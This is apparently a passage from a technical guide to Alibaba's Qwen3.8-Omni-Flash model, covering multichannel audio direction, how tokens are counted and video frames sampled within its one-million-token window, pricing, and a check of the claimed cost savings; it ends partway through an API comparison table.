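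### How two or four channels carry direction

A single microphone records how air pressure changes at one point. A voice on the left therefore produces nearly the same recording as the same voice equally far away on the right, apart from echoes in the room.

With two microphones, a voice on the left reaches the left one slightly earlier and often slightly louder. For a distant source, the time difference is

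$$\Delta t = \frac{d \sin\theta}{c}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the microphones, $\theta$ the angle away from straight ahead and $c$ the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With microphones 20 centimetres apart and a voice 30 degrees to the left, the difference is 0.29 milliseconds, or between four and five measurements at 16,000 per second.

A voice 30 degrees to the left produces the same time difference between two channels whether it is in front of the microphones or behind them. A voice directly to the left produces that same difference if the microphones are only 10 centimetres apart. Without knowing the spacing, a model can tell left from right but can't work out the exact angle from timing alone.

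Four-channel ambisonic audio removes most of this ambiguity. In the first-order format (FOA), one channel, W, records sound equally from all directions. The other three record it along an axis each: Y for left and right, Z for up and down, and X for front and back. For a voice with signal $s$, at angle $\theta$ to the left and angle $\varphi$ above the horizon, they are

$$W = s,\quad Y = s\sin\theta\cos\varphi,\quad Z = s\sin\varphi,\quad X = s\cos\theta\cos\varphi$$

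If the voice is at microphone height and 30 degrees to the left, X is 0.87 times W, Y is 0.5 times W and Z is zero. If it moves to the mirror-image position behind the microphone, X becomes −0.87 times W and the other channels stay the same. The four channels together therefore give the voice's direction in three dimensions.

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash accepts two-channel stereo and four-channel first-order ambisonics (FOA) audio, but it only uses the direction of sounds if the request sets `use_multichannel` to true. The default is false, which makes the service treat all audio as mono. Alibaba Cloud doesn't describe the conversion, but a common method is to average the channels, which loses direction. A voice with strength 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right averages to 0.75, as does a voice with those strengths reversed. Meeting minutes and subtitles don't need direction, which may be why the default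 is false.

Alibaba expects the four channels in the order W, Y, Z, X, but some older ambisonic recordings use W, X, Y, Z. In such a file, the service would read the front-back channel as the left-right one, and a voice straight ahead would seem to come from the left. The file would still pass the channel-count check in Alibaba's guide. A two-channel file can also be mono, with the same signal copied into both channels. Subtracting one channel from the other reveals this, since the result is silence.

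In live use, the program has to declare the number of channels and their layout before sending any sound. The layout is `raw_mic_array` for two channels and `foa_ambix` for four. Alibaba counts spatial input as twice the usual number of audio tokens in both cases. It documents live spatial input only for WebSocket, so the developer can't combine it with WebRTC's built-in echo cancellation. Adding separate noise or echo processing could disturb the small differences between channels that indicate the sound's direction.

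DoNews's machine-written launch item described the live model as the first that can locate sounds by ear, but gave no accuracy figure. A buyer can test this by recording a person speaking from known positions around the microphones, asking the model where each sentence came from, and then repeating the test with the same recording in mono. The model may still name a side in mono by guessing from the picture or from how faint the sound is. If its answers are just as accurate in mono, they are coming from such hints.

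### Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live

Alibaba has continued to develop its voice-only models. It updated Qwen-Audio's live model on 23 September and cut its price by about 85%. On 30 November it released Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, which can listen while it speaks.

Earlier live models could send and receive sound at the same time, but they relied on a turn-detection setting to determine when to reply. Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live puts the user's speech and its own speaking state on a single timeline and continuously determines what to say and when, according to 凤凰网科技's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026). If it stops by mistake or cuts in too early, it can use the context to recover.

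It can also keep talking while Alibaba's background model or a company's existing agent works on a slow task. A user could ask it to find a time for the next project meeting, then add "but not Friday" or cancel the request while the search is running. A "collaboration harness" coordinates this, though the report doesn't connect it with Qwen-Live Harness.

In the reported tests, the model took its turn 99.2% of the time when the user finished speaking. It kept talking 96.9% of the time when the user only murmured agreement. On the FDB-V3 benchmark, it scored 92.1 for making the right tool calls but completed only 58% of tasks at the first attempt. The 58% figure is more relevant to booking appointments or changing orders, so a company would want a confirmation step before a booking or change takes effect.

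The model is still a preview, and Alibaba planned to add singing, dialects and emotional expression in stages from early December. It is a voice model, so it doesn't replace Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime for users who need to show a chart.

### Comparable models from Google and OpenAI

Google announced Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March (Wu and Ding, 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*). It is a close match for Alibaba's live omni model, taking text, images, audio and video and answering in text and speech. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists function calling and an input limit of 131,072 tokens, two-thirds of Alibaba's. Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* reports that the model is better than its predecessor at ignoring background traffic or television and at completing tasks in noisy places. By September, Alibaba was comparing its file model with Gemini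 3.8 Flash, so Google may also have a newer live model.

OpenAI's counterpart in the mid-2026 comparisons is GPT-Realtime-2. 智东西's *阿里发实时语音交互模型！毫秒级响应不降智，还能边听边打断* (2026) reported that in May, a preview of Qwen-Audio 3.0 ranked above GPT-Realtime-2's "High" setting in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, scoring 97.6% for reasoning from speech and 97.8% for conversational flow. In Alibaba's own tests, the Plus version of Qwen-Audio 3.0 scored only slightly lower on questions in everyday speech (90.5) than on formally worded questions (92.5).

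These results are for Qwen-Audio and don't apply to Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime, which is a separate model. Someone choosing between the omni model and its rivals would learn more by testing each on the same calls, with the same microphones and background noise, and counting how often it interrupts a caller, fails to reply or calls the wrong tool.

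## Fitting long recordings into one million tokens

One million tokens can hold about 39 hours of sound, but less than 28 minutes of 720p video at the highest level of detail available under Alibaba's default settings. The service accepts two-hour videos because it takes fewer and smaller frames from long files. The model therefore receives the full soundtrack of a long recording but only a small sample of its images.

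### Sound

Alibaba Cloud counts seven tokens for each second of audio and rounds anything shorter than a second up to one second. An hour of audio therefore uses 25,200 tokens. The longest file it accepts is three hours, which uses 75,600 tokens, or less than 8% of the window. Thirteen such files, totaling 39 hours, would nearly fill the window with 982,800 tokens.

Alibaba counts seven tokens per second of audio for both Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni. The encoder in Qwen3.5-Omni produces only 6.25 tokens per second, so Alibaba probably rounds the rate up. A 100-second recording should therefore count as about 700 tokens, even if Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash still uses the older encoder.

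The question, the reasoning and the answer must also fit in the context window. Alibaba Cloud publishes limits for the sibling Qwen3.8-Flash, which accepts at most 983,616 tokens of input in thinking mode. That leaves 16,384 tokens for the reasoning and answer. If the omni model has the same limits, 39 hours of audio would fit, with about 800 tokens left for the question.

A full transcript of those 39 hours would not fit in one reply, because Qwen3.8-Flash can write at most 131,072 tokens at a time. At 150 spoken words a minute and roughly four tokens for every three English words, that is enough for about 11 hours of speech, or less with speaker names and timestamps. The model can summarize or search far more material in one request than it can transcribe.

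### Still images

An image uses two tokens plus one for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. The minimum is 24 squares and the default maximum is 1,280. The service shrinks larger images to fit. A setting called `vl_high_resolution_images` raises the maximum to 16,384.

A full-HD slide (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) exceeds the default maximum. According to Alibaba's script, the service shrinks it to 1,504 by 832 pixels, which uses 1,224 tokens. With the high-resolution setting, the slide stays almost full size and uses 2,042 tokens. The difference is larger for an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch. By default, the service shrinks the page from 2,480 by 3,508 pixels to 960 by 1,344, which uses 1,262 tokens but may make small print unreadable. Keeping the detail uses 8,582 tokens.

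### Limits on files

Alibaba also limits the number, size and length of files in a request to Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash:

| | Audio | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest file | 3 hours | – | 2 hours |
| Largest file, sent as a web address | 2 GB | 20 MB | 2 GB |
| Most files, sent as web addresses | 2,048 | 2,048 | 64 |
| Largest file, sent inside the request | Under 10 MB once encoded | Not stated | Under 10 MB once encoded |

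A request often fills the window before it reaches these counts. The service accepts 2,048 images, but only about 800 full-HD slides fit at the default setting. Sixty-four video clips fit only if each lasts no more than about 25 seconds.

File size can also be the tighter limit. A two-hour video stays under the 2 GB limit only if it averages less than about 2.2 megabits per second, and many recordings need compressing first to meet that. An uncompressed four-channel audio recording with 48,000 16-bit measurements per second per channel reaches 2 GB after about an hour and a half.

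Sending a file inside the request means converting it to Base64, a text encoding that makes it a third larger. The original therefore has to be smaller than 7.5 MB, or about eight minutes of MP3 at 128 kilobits per second. The program needs to put longer recordings at a web address that Alibaba's servers can reach.

### How the service samples a video

Alibaba publishes a short script that estimates how many tokens the pictures in a video will use. It works in five steps:

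1. The script reads the video's width, height, frame rate and total number of frames. From these it calculates the length, ignoring a final fraction of a second if that fraction is half a second or less.
2. It multiplies the length in seconds by two, for two frames a second. The result has to be between 2 and 2,048 and can't exceed the number of frames in the file.
3. It works out how large each frame may be. No frame may have more than 640 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. There is also a budget for the whole video, which the script divides among the frames, so more frames mean a smaller allowance for each.
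4. It rounds the width and height to multiples of 32. If the frame is over its allowance, the script shrinks both sides by the same factor and rounds them down. It enlarges frames that have fewer than 64 squares.
5. It counts one token per square for every two frames, and adds two.

For a video of $T$ seconds, the number of frames $n$, the largest number of squares per frame $q$ and the number of visual tokens $V$ are

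$$n = \min(2T,\ 2048), \qquad q = \min\left(640,\ \frac{360{,}448}{n}\right), \qquad V = \left\lceil \frac{n}{2} \right\rceil ab + 2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of squares across and down after resizing, so that $ab$ is at most $q$. (This leaves out the rules for very short or very small videos.) The number 360,448 is twice the video's total budget of 180,224 squares, because each token covers two frames.

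The pictures in one video therefore never use more than about 180,000 tokens, or 18% of the window, however long the video is. Alibaba uses the same script and budget for Qwen3.5-Omni, so a single file gets no more visual tokens than before, even though the new model's window is about four times as large. The length limit has doubled to two hours, so the same budget may have to cover twice as much video.

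### One hour and two hours at 720p

A one-hour 720p video has frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels. Sampling two frames a second would give 7,200 frames, so the script cuts the number to 2,048. Each frame may then have 360,448 ÷ 2,048 = 176 squares. A full-size frame has 900, so the script divides each side by the square root of 900 ÷ 176, which is 2.26. This gives about 566 by 318 pixels, and rounding down to whole squares gives 544 by 288 pixels, or 17 by 9 squares. Each of the 1,024 pairs of frames therefore takes 153 tokens, and two extra tokens bring the total to 156,674.

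A two-hour video would have 14,400 frames at two a second. The script again cuts them to 2,048, and every later step is the same, so the pictures again take 156,674 tokens. Only the sound doubles, from 25,200 tokens to 50,400. The totals for these and some shorter 720p videos are:

| Length | Frames | Seconds between frames | Frame size | Visual tokens | Sound tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
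| 1 minute | 120 | 0.5 | 1,056 × 576 | 35,642 | 420 | 36,062 |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 0.5 | 1,024 × 576 | 172,802 | 2,100 | 174,902 |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | 0.5 | 576 × 320 | 162,002 | 6,300 | 168,302 |
| 30 minutes | 2,048 | 0.88 | 544 × 288 | 156,674 | 12,600 | 169,274 |
| 1 hour | 2,048 | 1.76 | 544 × 288 | 156,674 | 25,200 | 181,874 |
| 2 hours | 2,048 | 3.52 | 544 × 288 | 156,674 | 50,400 | 207,074 |

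A five-minute clip uses more visual tokens than a two-hour film. Each frame can have the full 640 squares in videos up to about 4.7 minutes long. In longer videos, the frames shrink to stay within the total budget. At about 17 minutes, the video reaches 2,048 frames, and beyond that length the frames stay the same size but are spaced further apart. A two-hour film fills about a fifth of the context window, with one frame every three and a half seconds.

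Uploading the same video in 1080p or 4K doesn't change these figures, because the script shrinks the larger frames to the same sizes. A team with a file over the 2 GB limit can therefore reduce it to 720p and lose very little.

### What the model misses in a long video

Suppose a label on the presenter's chart in the recorded project meeting is 20 pixels high. Resizing would shrink it to 16 pixels in a short clip and to 8 in the hour-long file, which is probably too small to read reliably if the label is a string of digits.

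The model can also miss brief events. If the presenter's finger touches a bar for half a second, a clip of up to 17 minutes will almost always contain a frame of it. With evenly spaced frames, the chance falls to about 28% in the hour-long recording and 14% in a two-hour one. Without that frame, the model may still name a bar by guessing from the conversation.

The encoder may lose further information. The script counts tokens for two frames at a time, so the encoder probably merges them in pairs. In a two-hour film, the two frames in a pair are 3.5 seconds apart and can come from different shots.

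Sound keeps its seven tokens per second throughout, so long recordings suit questions that the soundtrack can answer, such as who agreed to what, much better than questions about small text or quick movements. Alibaba's recommended prompt for detailed descriptions includes an instruction not to reduce detail as a video gets longer. This can stop the model from summarising too much, but it can't restore frames that the service didn't sample.

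### Whether users can change the sampling

Alibaba's guide advises users to match the frame rate to the content and describes results as stable at up to 15 frames a second. But none of its sample calls for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash sets the frame rate.

Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI Chat* reference does describe such a setting, `fps`, with values from 0.1 to 10, along with `max_pixels` for the size of a frame and `total_pixels` for the whole video. However, the page dates from March 2026, six months before the model's release, and says these controls apply to Qwen's vision models. The guide recommends `max_pixels` values for Qwen3.5-Omni, so at least that setting seems to have worked on an omni model too.

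Changing `max_pixels` would make little difference to a long video. The guide's lowest recommended value, 230,400 pixels, is already larger than the 156,672 pixels in each frame of an hour-long recording, so it wouldn't shrink the frames. Raising the value wouldn't sharpen them, because the total budget determines their size.

The script doesn't give useful estimates for other frame rates. Changing its rate from two to four doubles the number of frames, but the last step then divides by four instead of two, so the estimate for a one-minute clip stays at 35,642. The guide warns that higher rates cost more, so the division seems to be correct only at the default rate.

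A customer can test whether the `fps` setting works by filming a counter that changes four times a second and asking the model to list the numbers. At two frames a second, the model can see only about half of them. If adding `fps` to the request produces the missing numbers, the setting works. Other limits may still apply, such as the limit of 2,048 frames, which a video at 15 frames a second would reach after about two and a quarter minutes.

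A program can also choose the frames itself, without any of these settings, because the service accepts a list of 2 to 2,048 images as a video. For a meeting with slides, it may be better to send the slides as separate images and the sound as an audio file. Forty full-HD slides in high resolution and an hour of audio come to 106,880 tokens, compared with 181,874 for the video, and the text on the slides stays sharp. The program has to state in the prompt when each slide was on screen. This approach loses the presenter's gestures, so it wouldn't show which figure the presenter was pointing to when saying "this figure is wrong".

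### When to split a video

Splitting a recording gives each piece its own budget, if the service treats each file separately, as the script suggests. For a one-hour 720p video, the results are:

| Pieces | Seconds between frames | Frame size | Total tokens | Fewest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 60 minutes | 1.76 | 544 × 288 | 181,874 | 1 |
| 2 of 30 minutes | 0.88 | 544 × 288 | 338,548 | 1 |
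| 4 of 15 minutes | 0.5 | 576 × 320 | 673,208 | 1 |
| 12 of 5 minutes | 0.5 | 1,024 × 576 | 2,098,824 | 3 |

Splitting the recording into four pieces instead of one improves the timing but hardly changes the size of the picture. That would help with catching a gesture, but not with reading a small label. Reading small text requires pieces of about five minutes or less, which brings the total to more than two million tokens.

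Alibaba's recommendations for Qwen3.5-Omni fit this pattern. The company recommends videos of up to an hour for quick, cheap reviews, up to four minutes for standard analysis, and up to two minutes for scenes with several speakers or a lot going on. Frames start to shrink just past four minutes. Alibaba also recommends short audio clips, up to two minutes for standard analysis and one minute for fine detail, even though sound is never thinned out. This suggests the model also describes short recordings more thoroughly for reasons unrelated to sampling, perhaps because it tends to compress a long recording into an answer of limited length.

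Users can save tokens by sending the whole recording with only a thin sample of frames to find the right moment, then sending a short clip of that moment in fine detail. The hour-long meeting takes 181,874 tokens and a two-minute clip takes another 72,122. The total of about 254,000 is roughly an eighth of what it would take to send everything in fine detail. This works when the soundtrack or the sampled frames show where to look, but not for finding a brief, silent event, such as somebody taking an object off a table, because the first pass may contain no trace of it.

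Splitting a recording creates some work. The pieces should overlap by a few seconds so that no sentence or action is lost at a boundary. The times in the answers will presumably start from zero in each piece, so the program has to add the piece's starting time. If the pieces go in separate requests, the same person may be "speaker 1" in one and "speaker 3" in the next. Answering a question about how somebody's position changed over the hour requires the whole recording or notes from every piece.

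### Where the large window helps

One video can fill only about a fifth of the window, so the extra room is useful mainly for other things, such as collections of files. A support team could send 100 five-minute calls in one request, using 210,000 tokens, and ask which complaints recur. One request can instead hold four two-hour films or five one-hour meetings.

An agent's history can also take up room in the window. If an agent is editing the hour-long recording and each tool call adds 5,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-Omni's window would have room for about 16 calls after the recording, while a one-million-token window would have room for about 160. 凤凰网科技 describes an experiment in which Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash spent 12 hours improving another model. The report doesn't specify how much history was in the window, and a harness can also keep a long task going by replacing old steps with summaries.

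A two-hour film leaves about 793,000 tokens of the window free, enough for more than 150 exchanges of 5,000 tokens each about the film. The Chat Completions API requires the program to send the conversation history, including the media, with every question. If the program uses the Responses API instead, it can send only the new question and the identifier of the previous response, which stays valid for seven days. This avoids uploading the history again, but the earlier material still takes up space in the window. Caching can lower the price of processing it again.

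Earlier reasoning can take up a lot of the context window. If a program sends the model's earlier reasoning back along with its answers, that reasoning counts as input. The setting that keeps it is on by default. In the guide's sample call, the reasoning was almost eight times as long as the answer. If the questions about a film are unrelated, the program can usually leave the earlier reasoning out.

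### How well the model is likely to use a full window

Flash-Next's retrieval scores give some reason to keep requests well below a million tokens. On MRCR, the test with eight nearly identical items, its score collapsed between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and fell further by a million. Recordings reach those lengths at very different points:

| Material in one request | Tokens | Position among the MRCR lengths |
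|---|---|---|
| One two-hour film | 207,074 | Below 256,000 |
| Ten one-hour meetings, sound only | 252,000 | Just below 256,000 |
| One one-hour meeting in four pieces | 673,208 | Between 512,000 and a million |
| Five one-hour meetings, with video | 909,370 | Close to a million |

A single file of any permitted length stays within the range where Flash-Next did well. Combining files in one request can exceed that range, even if the files are four pieces of the same meeting. Sending the pieces in separate requests keeps each request below 170,000 tokens. For ten weekly meetings, the audio alone fits just inside the range, but the videos together would exceed the model's context window.

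How much this matters depends on the question. Flash-Next still did well beyond 512,000 tokens on RULER, where the items to find are easier to tell apart. So a model might reliably find the only mention of a supplier in forty hours of meetings and still confuse the third change of deadline with the fifth. It is safer to ask about each meeting separately, requesting every remark about deadlines with its timestamp, and then put the ten short lists into a final request.

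These scores are weak evidence of how the omni model handles recordings, since both tests used text and the model may not share Flash-Next's design. The sudden drop after 256,000 tokens is consistent with the native window that 第一财经 reported for the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash. If Alibaba also extended the omni model's window beyond its native length, a similar drop would not be surprising.

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has a smaller context window, so its scores on long videos (LVBench) and long texts (AA-LCR) can't show how well a model handles 500,000 or a million tokens either. The scores are low enough to suggest that long material causes many errors even within that smaller window, particularly when an answer depends on combining several passages.

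The long-task benchmarks that 凤凰网科技 names for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash are the agent tests WildClawBench-MM, AgenticVBench and UniClawBench. They measure whether a model completes tasks with tools, so a good score doesn't show that it can find a remark 900,000 tokens back. The outlet's report includes no launch figures for recall near the one-million-token limit in audio, video or text.

A buyer who plans to use the full window can run such a test with their own recordings. The simplest version is to ask the same questions, with known answers from one meeting, three times: with that meeting alone, with enough other meetings to reach 500,000 tokens, and with enough to reach 900,000. In the longer inputs, the meeting should be tried near the beginning, in the middle and near the end, since a model may use some positions better than others. Some questions should have near-duplicates in the other meetings.

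Twenty questions at each length would be enough to reveal a collapse like the one on MRCR, but reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200. It also helps to ask about both the speech and the picture, because the sound has the same number of tokens per second at every length. If the model gets a spoken deadline right in the short input and wrong in the long one, thinner sampling can't be the cause.

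## What an hour of audio or video costs

Sending an hour of audio to Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash costs about 0.02 yuan (0.3 US cents) in most regions, and an hour of 720p video costs about 0.15 yuan (2 cents). At these prices, the bill often depends more on how much the model writes and how often a program resends the same recording than on the recording's length.

### The price list

In late November 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* gave these prices for the model, in yuan per million tokens:

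| Region | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Frankfurt, Virginia | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Singapore | 1.094 | 0.117 | 3.427 |

The input price is the same for text, images, audio and video. The cached price applies to material that Alibaba's servers have already processed for an earlier request.

The lowest input price is still the 0.8 yuan that TechNode reported on launch day. Alibaba had set the same input price for the sibling model Qwen3.8-Flash three weeks earlier. One day after releasing that model, Alibaba cut its input price from 1 yuan to 0.8 and its output price from 3 yuan to 2.7, according to 第一财经's *阿里云：8月27日12时起下调Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价* (2026).

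Buyers outside China may see prices of $0.15 for input, $0.47 for output and $0.016 for cached input, which match the Singapore prices at about 7.29 yuan to the dollar. The cloud company Vercel, which resells many developers' models, lists the same input and output prices for the sibling model in *Qwen 3.8 Flash*. At the same exchange rate, prices in the cheaper regions are about $0.11, $0.37 and $0.014.

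Frankfurt is cheaper than Singapore, but Alibaba lists the omni model there only with the "Global" deployment scope. A European customer who needs data processed within the EU may not be able to buy EU-only processing for this model. Qwen3.8-Flash does have an "EU" scope, which costs the same as Singapore.

Alibaba lists the same price per token for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash requests of any length, so five one-hour meetings with video (909,370 tokens) cost 0.73 yuan to send, whether together or separately. With the older Qwen3.6-Flash, every input token costs four times as much if the request exceeds 256,000 tokens.

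### Bills for one hour

The token counts for audio and 720p video give these costs in yuan:

| | Tokens | Most regions | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of audio | 25,200 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| One hour of video with sound | 181,874 | 0.146 | 0.199 |
| Two hours of video with sound | 207,074 | 0.166 | 0.227 |
| Output: minutes and reasoning | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Output: full transcript of one hour | 12,000 | 0.032 | 0.041 |

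The output lengths are assumptions. The transcript figure is based on 150 words a minute and excludes reasoning, but writing the transcript still costs more than sending the audio.

A company with 1,000 hours of recorded calls would pay about 20 yuan to send the audio and another 32 yuan for transcripts. For 1,000 hours of video, the input alone would cost about 146 yuan. Most of that is for the pictures, so it makes sense to send only the soundtrack when the questions are about what people said.

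Splitting the hour-long video into more pieces gives finer visual detail but raises the price. The input costs 0.54 yuan with four pieces and 1.68 yuan with twelve. For the recorded meeting, sending the sound with 40 sharp slides costs 0.09 yuan, less than sending the video.

### When reasoning dominates the bill

For short clips, the reasoning can cost far more than the recording. In the sample call from Alibaba Cloud, the audio lasted about 16 seconds. At the prices for most regions, 1,000 calls like it would cost 1.40 yuan:

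| | Tokens per call | Cost of 1,000 calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and question | 171 | 0.14 yuan | 10% |
| Reasoning | 416 | 1.12 yuan | 80% |
| Answer | 53 | 0.14 yuan | 10% |

If the model gave the same answer without thinking, the bill would fall by 80%. It is worth checking whether it does on a few dozen clips before processing a large archive.

An output token costs 3.4 times as much as an input token, so about 7,500 tokens of reasoning cost as much as an hour of audio, and about 54,000 cost as much as an hour of video. Most questions about a long video probably need far less reasoning than that, but Alibaba Cloud allows the related Qwen3.8-Flash up to 262,144 tokens of it. If the omni model has the same limit, the reasoning for a single answer could cost 0.71 yuan, almost five times as much as the hour of video.

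### Ten questions about the same recording

Suppose a user asks ten separate questions about a one-hour recording. Each question takes 100 tokens, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in response, including reasoning. The totals in yuan, at the prices for most regions, are:

| | Hour of audio | Hour of 720p video |
|---|---|---|
| Ten requests without caching | 0.229 | 1.483 |
| Ten requests, with the recording cached for the last nine | 0.071 | 0.337 |
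| One request containing all ten questions | 0.048 | 0.173 |

Caching saves 69% on the audio and 77% on the video. Putting all the questions in one request saves more, but only works when the user knows every question in advance. If the ten questions form a conversation, the program also sends the earlier questions and answers each time, which adds at most 0.04 yuan here.

Caching is automatic, so users don't have to turn it on, but a cache hit isn't guaranteed. On Vercel's page for the sibling model, the cache hit rate was 74%. Each miss on the hour-long video adds 0.127 yuan to the bill. Some of Alibaba's other models also offer explicit caching, which costs 125% of the input price to store material and typically 10% to reuse it. Alibaba's guide mentions only automatic caching for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

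Putting the recording before the question probably makes later questions about the same recording cheaper, because caches of this kind generally compare requests from the beginning and stop at the first difference. The guide's audio sample puts the question first. A developer who copies that order and changes the question each time may pay the full price for the recording with every request. The `cached_tokens` count in each reply shows whether the cache worked.

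### Tool calls and web search

The cost of running an agent depends heavily on caching, because the agent normally resends the recording after every tool call. Suppose an agent editing the hour-long video makes 50 requests, and each tool result adds 5,000 tokens to the history. The input would cost about 12.2 yuan without caching and 1.8 yuan if the cache worked every time. The cost of a long task therefore depends on the number of requests as well as the hours of video.

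Web search can add to the bill in two ways. The search results usually count as input, so 10,000 tokens of web pages would add 0.008 yuan. Alibaba may also charge a fee per search, which customers can check in the Model Studio console for their region. At a hypothetical 0.01 yuan per search, two searches would cost as much as sending an hour of audio.

### Live conversation costs more

In Beijing, Alibaba Cloud charges 6 yuan per million tokens for audio input to Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime and 1.5 yuan for text, images and video. Output costs 12 yuan per million tokens for audio and 4.5 yuan for text. Users pay for both the audio and the text of a spoken reply, whereas with the Qwen3.5 live models they paid only for the audio. Prices in Singapore are 12% to 14% higher.

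An hour of audio input would therefore cost 0.15 yuan if Alibaba charged for each second once, which is 7.5 times the cost of sending the same hour as a file. The bill could be several times higher if Alibaba also charges for the earlier conversation with each new reply. Recording the usage figures after every turn of a ten-minute test call would show whether it does.

Speech output from Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash is still 96% cheaper than from the live version of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which costs 300 yuan per million tokens for spoken replies. This comparison excludes the charge for the accompanying text.

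### Checking the 98% and 93% claims

On launch day, 凤凰网科技 reported that the input price had fallen by more than 98% for an hour of audio and more than 93% for an hour of video with sound. These figures are consistent with a comparison to Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which costs 53 yuan per million tokens for audio and 7 yuan for pictures in Beijing.

The audio claim is correct. Both models use seven tokens per second, so the whole saving comes from the price per token:

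$$1 - \frac{0.8}{53} = 98.5\%$$

(By contrast, the saving over the older Qwen3-Omni-Flash comes partly from using fewer tokens. That model uses 12.5 tokens per second at 15.8 yuan per million, so an hour costs 0.71 yuan.)

The two models also use the same number of tokens for a given video. The price of picture tokens fell by 88.6% and the price of sound tokens by 98.5%, so the overall saving on a video is between those two figures, and it is larger when sound makes up more of the total.

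Alibaba reportedly calculated the video figure from two minutes of 720p material at one frame per second, multiplied by 30 to represent an hour. If each pair of frames takes the same number of tokens as at the default rate, the two minutes come to 35,642 picture tokens and 840 sound tokens. The results for this method and for an actual hour-long file are quite different:

| Material | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Saving |
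|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of audio | 1.336 yuan | 0.020 yuan | 98.5% |
| One hour-long 720p file | 2.432 yuan | 0.146 yuan | 94.0% |
| Two-minute 720p clip, multiplied by 30 | 8.820 yuan | 0.876 yuan | 90.1% |

Multiplying the clip's cost by 30 gives six times the cost of the hour-long file on the new model. That figure is a fair estimate for 30 separate clips at that frame rate, but it is far too high for one long upload, because each video has a fixed budget and the service uses fewer and smaller frames to keep a long file within it.

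The saving is therefore more than 93%, as claimed, for an hour-long file, but not for the reported method at the November prices. At 720p, the saving passes 93% at a file length of about 40 minutes. With the scaled-up clip, the new model would have to use about 30% fewer tokens than expected to reach a 93% saving.

The token count for video at one frame per second is uncertain. Qwen3.5-Omni can reportedly process just over 400 seconds of such video, which suggests up to 640 tokens per second. At that rate, an hour would cost 1.84 yuan on the new model, a saving of 89%. Alibaba may have based its claim on a different token count or earlier prices.

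The comparison also favors the new model because it is between a Flash model and an older Plus model. Compared with Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, the new model costs 95.6% less for an hour of audio and 82% less for the hour-long video. These are the relevant budgeting figures for customers who already use the older Flash model.

Both claims cover only input, and the new model produces more output because it reasons by default. For the 16-second sample clip, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus would cost about 0.0086 yuan if it gave an answer of the same length without reasoning. The new model costs 0.0014 yuan, which is 84% less. The saving over the older Flash version on the same clip is only about half.

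### Comparing prices with other models

Alibaba now charges about as much for its omni model as other developers charge for small text models. On Alibaba's platform, GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu AI costs 0.8 yuan for input and 2.8 yuan for output, and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash costs 1 yuan and 4 yuan. Alibaba has dropped the high audio surcharge it applied to its earlier omni models.

Transcribing the audio with a separate program saves little, if anything, on a single question. Sending an hour of audio to the omni model costs 0.020 yuan, while reading a 12,000-token transcript with Qwen3.8-Flash costs about 0.010 yuan, so separate transcription is cheaper only if it costs less than about 0.01 yuan per hour. It becomes more attractive when people ask many questions about the same recording, because each question needs only the transcript.

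Specialised services can be much more expensive. Alibaba estimates that audio translation with Qwen-MT-Uni costs 0.3 yuan per minute, or 18 yuan per hour. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash could process the same hour of audio and write a 12,000-token translation for about 0.05 yuan, plus the cost of reasoning. The price difference is large enough to justify testing whether the cheaper translation is good enough.

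For models from other companies, such as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, comparing the price per million tokens can be misleading. The cost of an hour of audio is

$$C = \frac{3600\,r\,p}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $r$ is the number of tokens per second and $p$ the price per million tokens. An older Alibaba model, Qwen-Audio, uses 25 tokens per second. A competitor with that rate would have to charge no more than 0.22 yuan ($0.03) per million tokens to match Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash on audio.

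An hour-long 720p video costs 0.146 yuan, or about two US cents, with Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. A competitor may charge more because it uses more or larger frames, which could be worth paying for if the task involves small text or quick movements. The fairest comparison is to send the same ten recordings and questions to both models and divide each total bill, including reasoning and failed attempts, by the number of correct answers.

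## Getting transcripts and descriptions that can be checked

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash can write an invented sentence as fluently as a correct one, so users need output that a person or program can compare with the recording, such as lines with timestamps and speaker labels. They also need to check a sample of it.

### From file to answer

One damaged stretch in a file can make the request fail, so it helps to check that the file decodes to the end before uploading it. Alibaba Cloud suggests using the free program FFmpeg with the command `ffmpeg -v error -xerror -i input.mp4 -f null -`, which decodes the file without saving anything and stops at the first error. Re-encoding the picture as H.264 and the sound as AAC, two common formats, may fix a faulty file. It can't restore missing frames or sound, so a file with gaps needs a new export from the original.

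The program then sends the file through one of two interfaces:

| | Chat Completions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions and media | The program resends them | Alibaba keeps them available for seven days |
| Video on the user's computer | Can go inside the request if small | Needs a web address |
| Frame rate | Not in the samples for this model | `fps` |
| Thinking effort | `reasoning_effort` | `reasoning.effort` |
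| JSON output | `response_format` | `text.format` |

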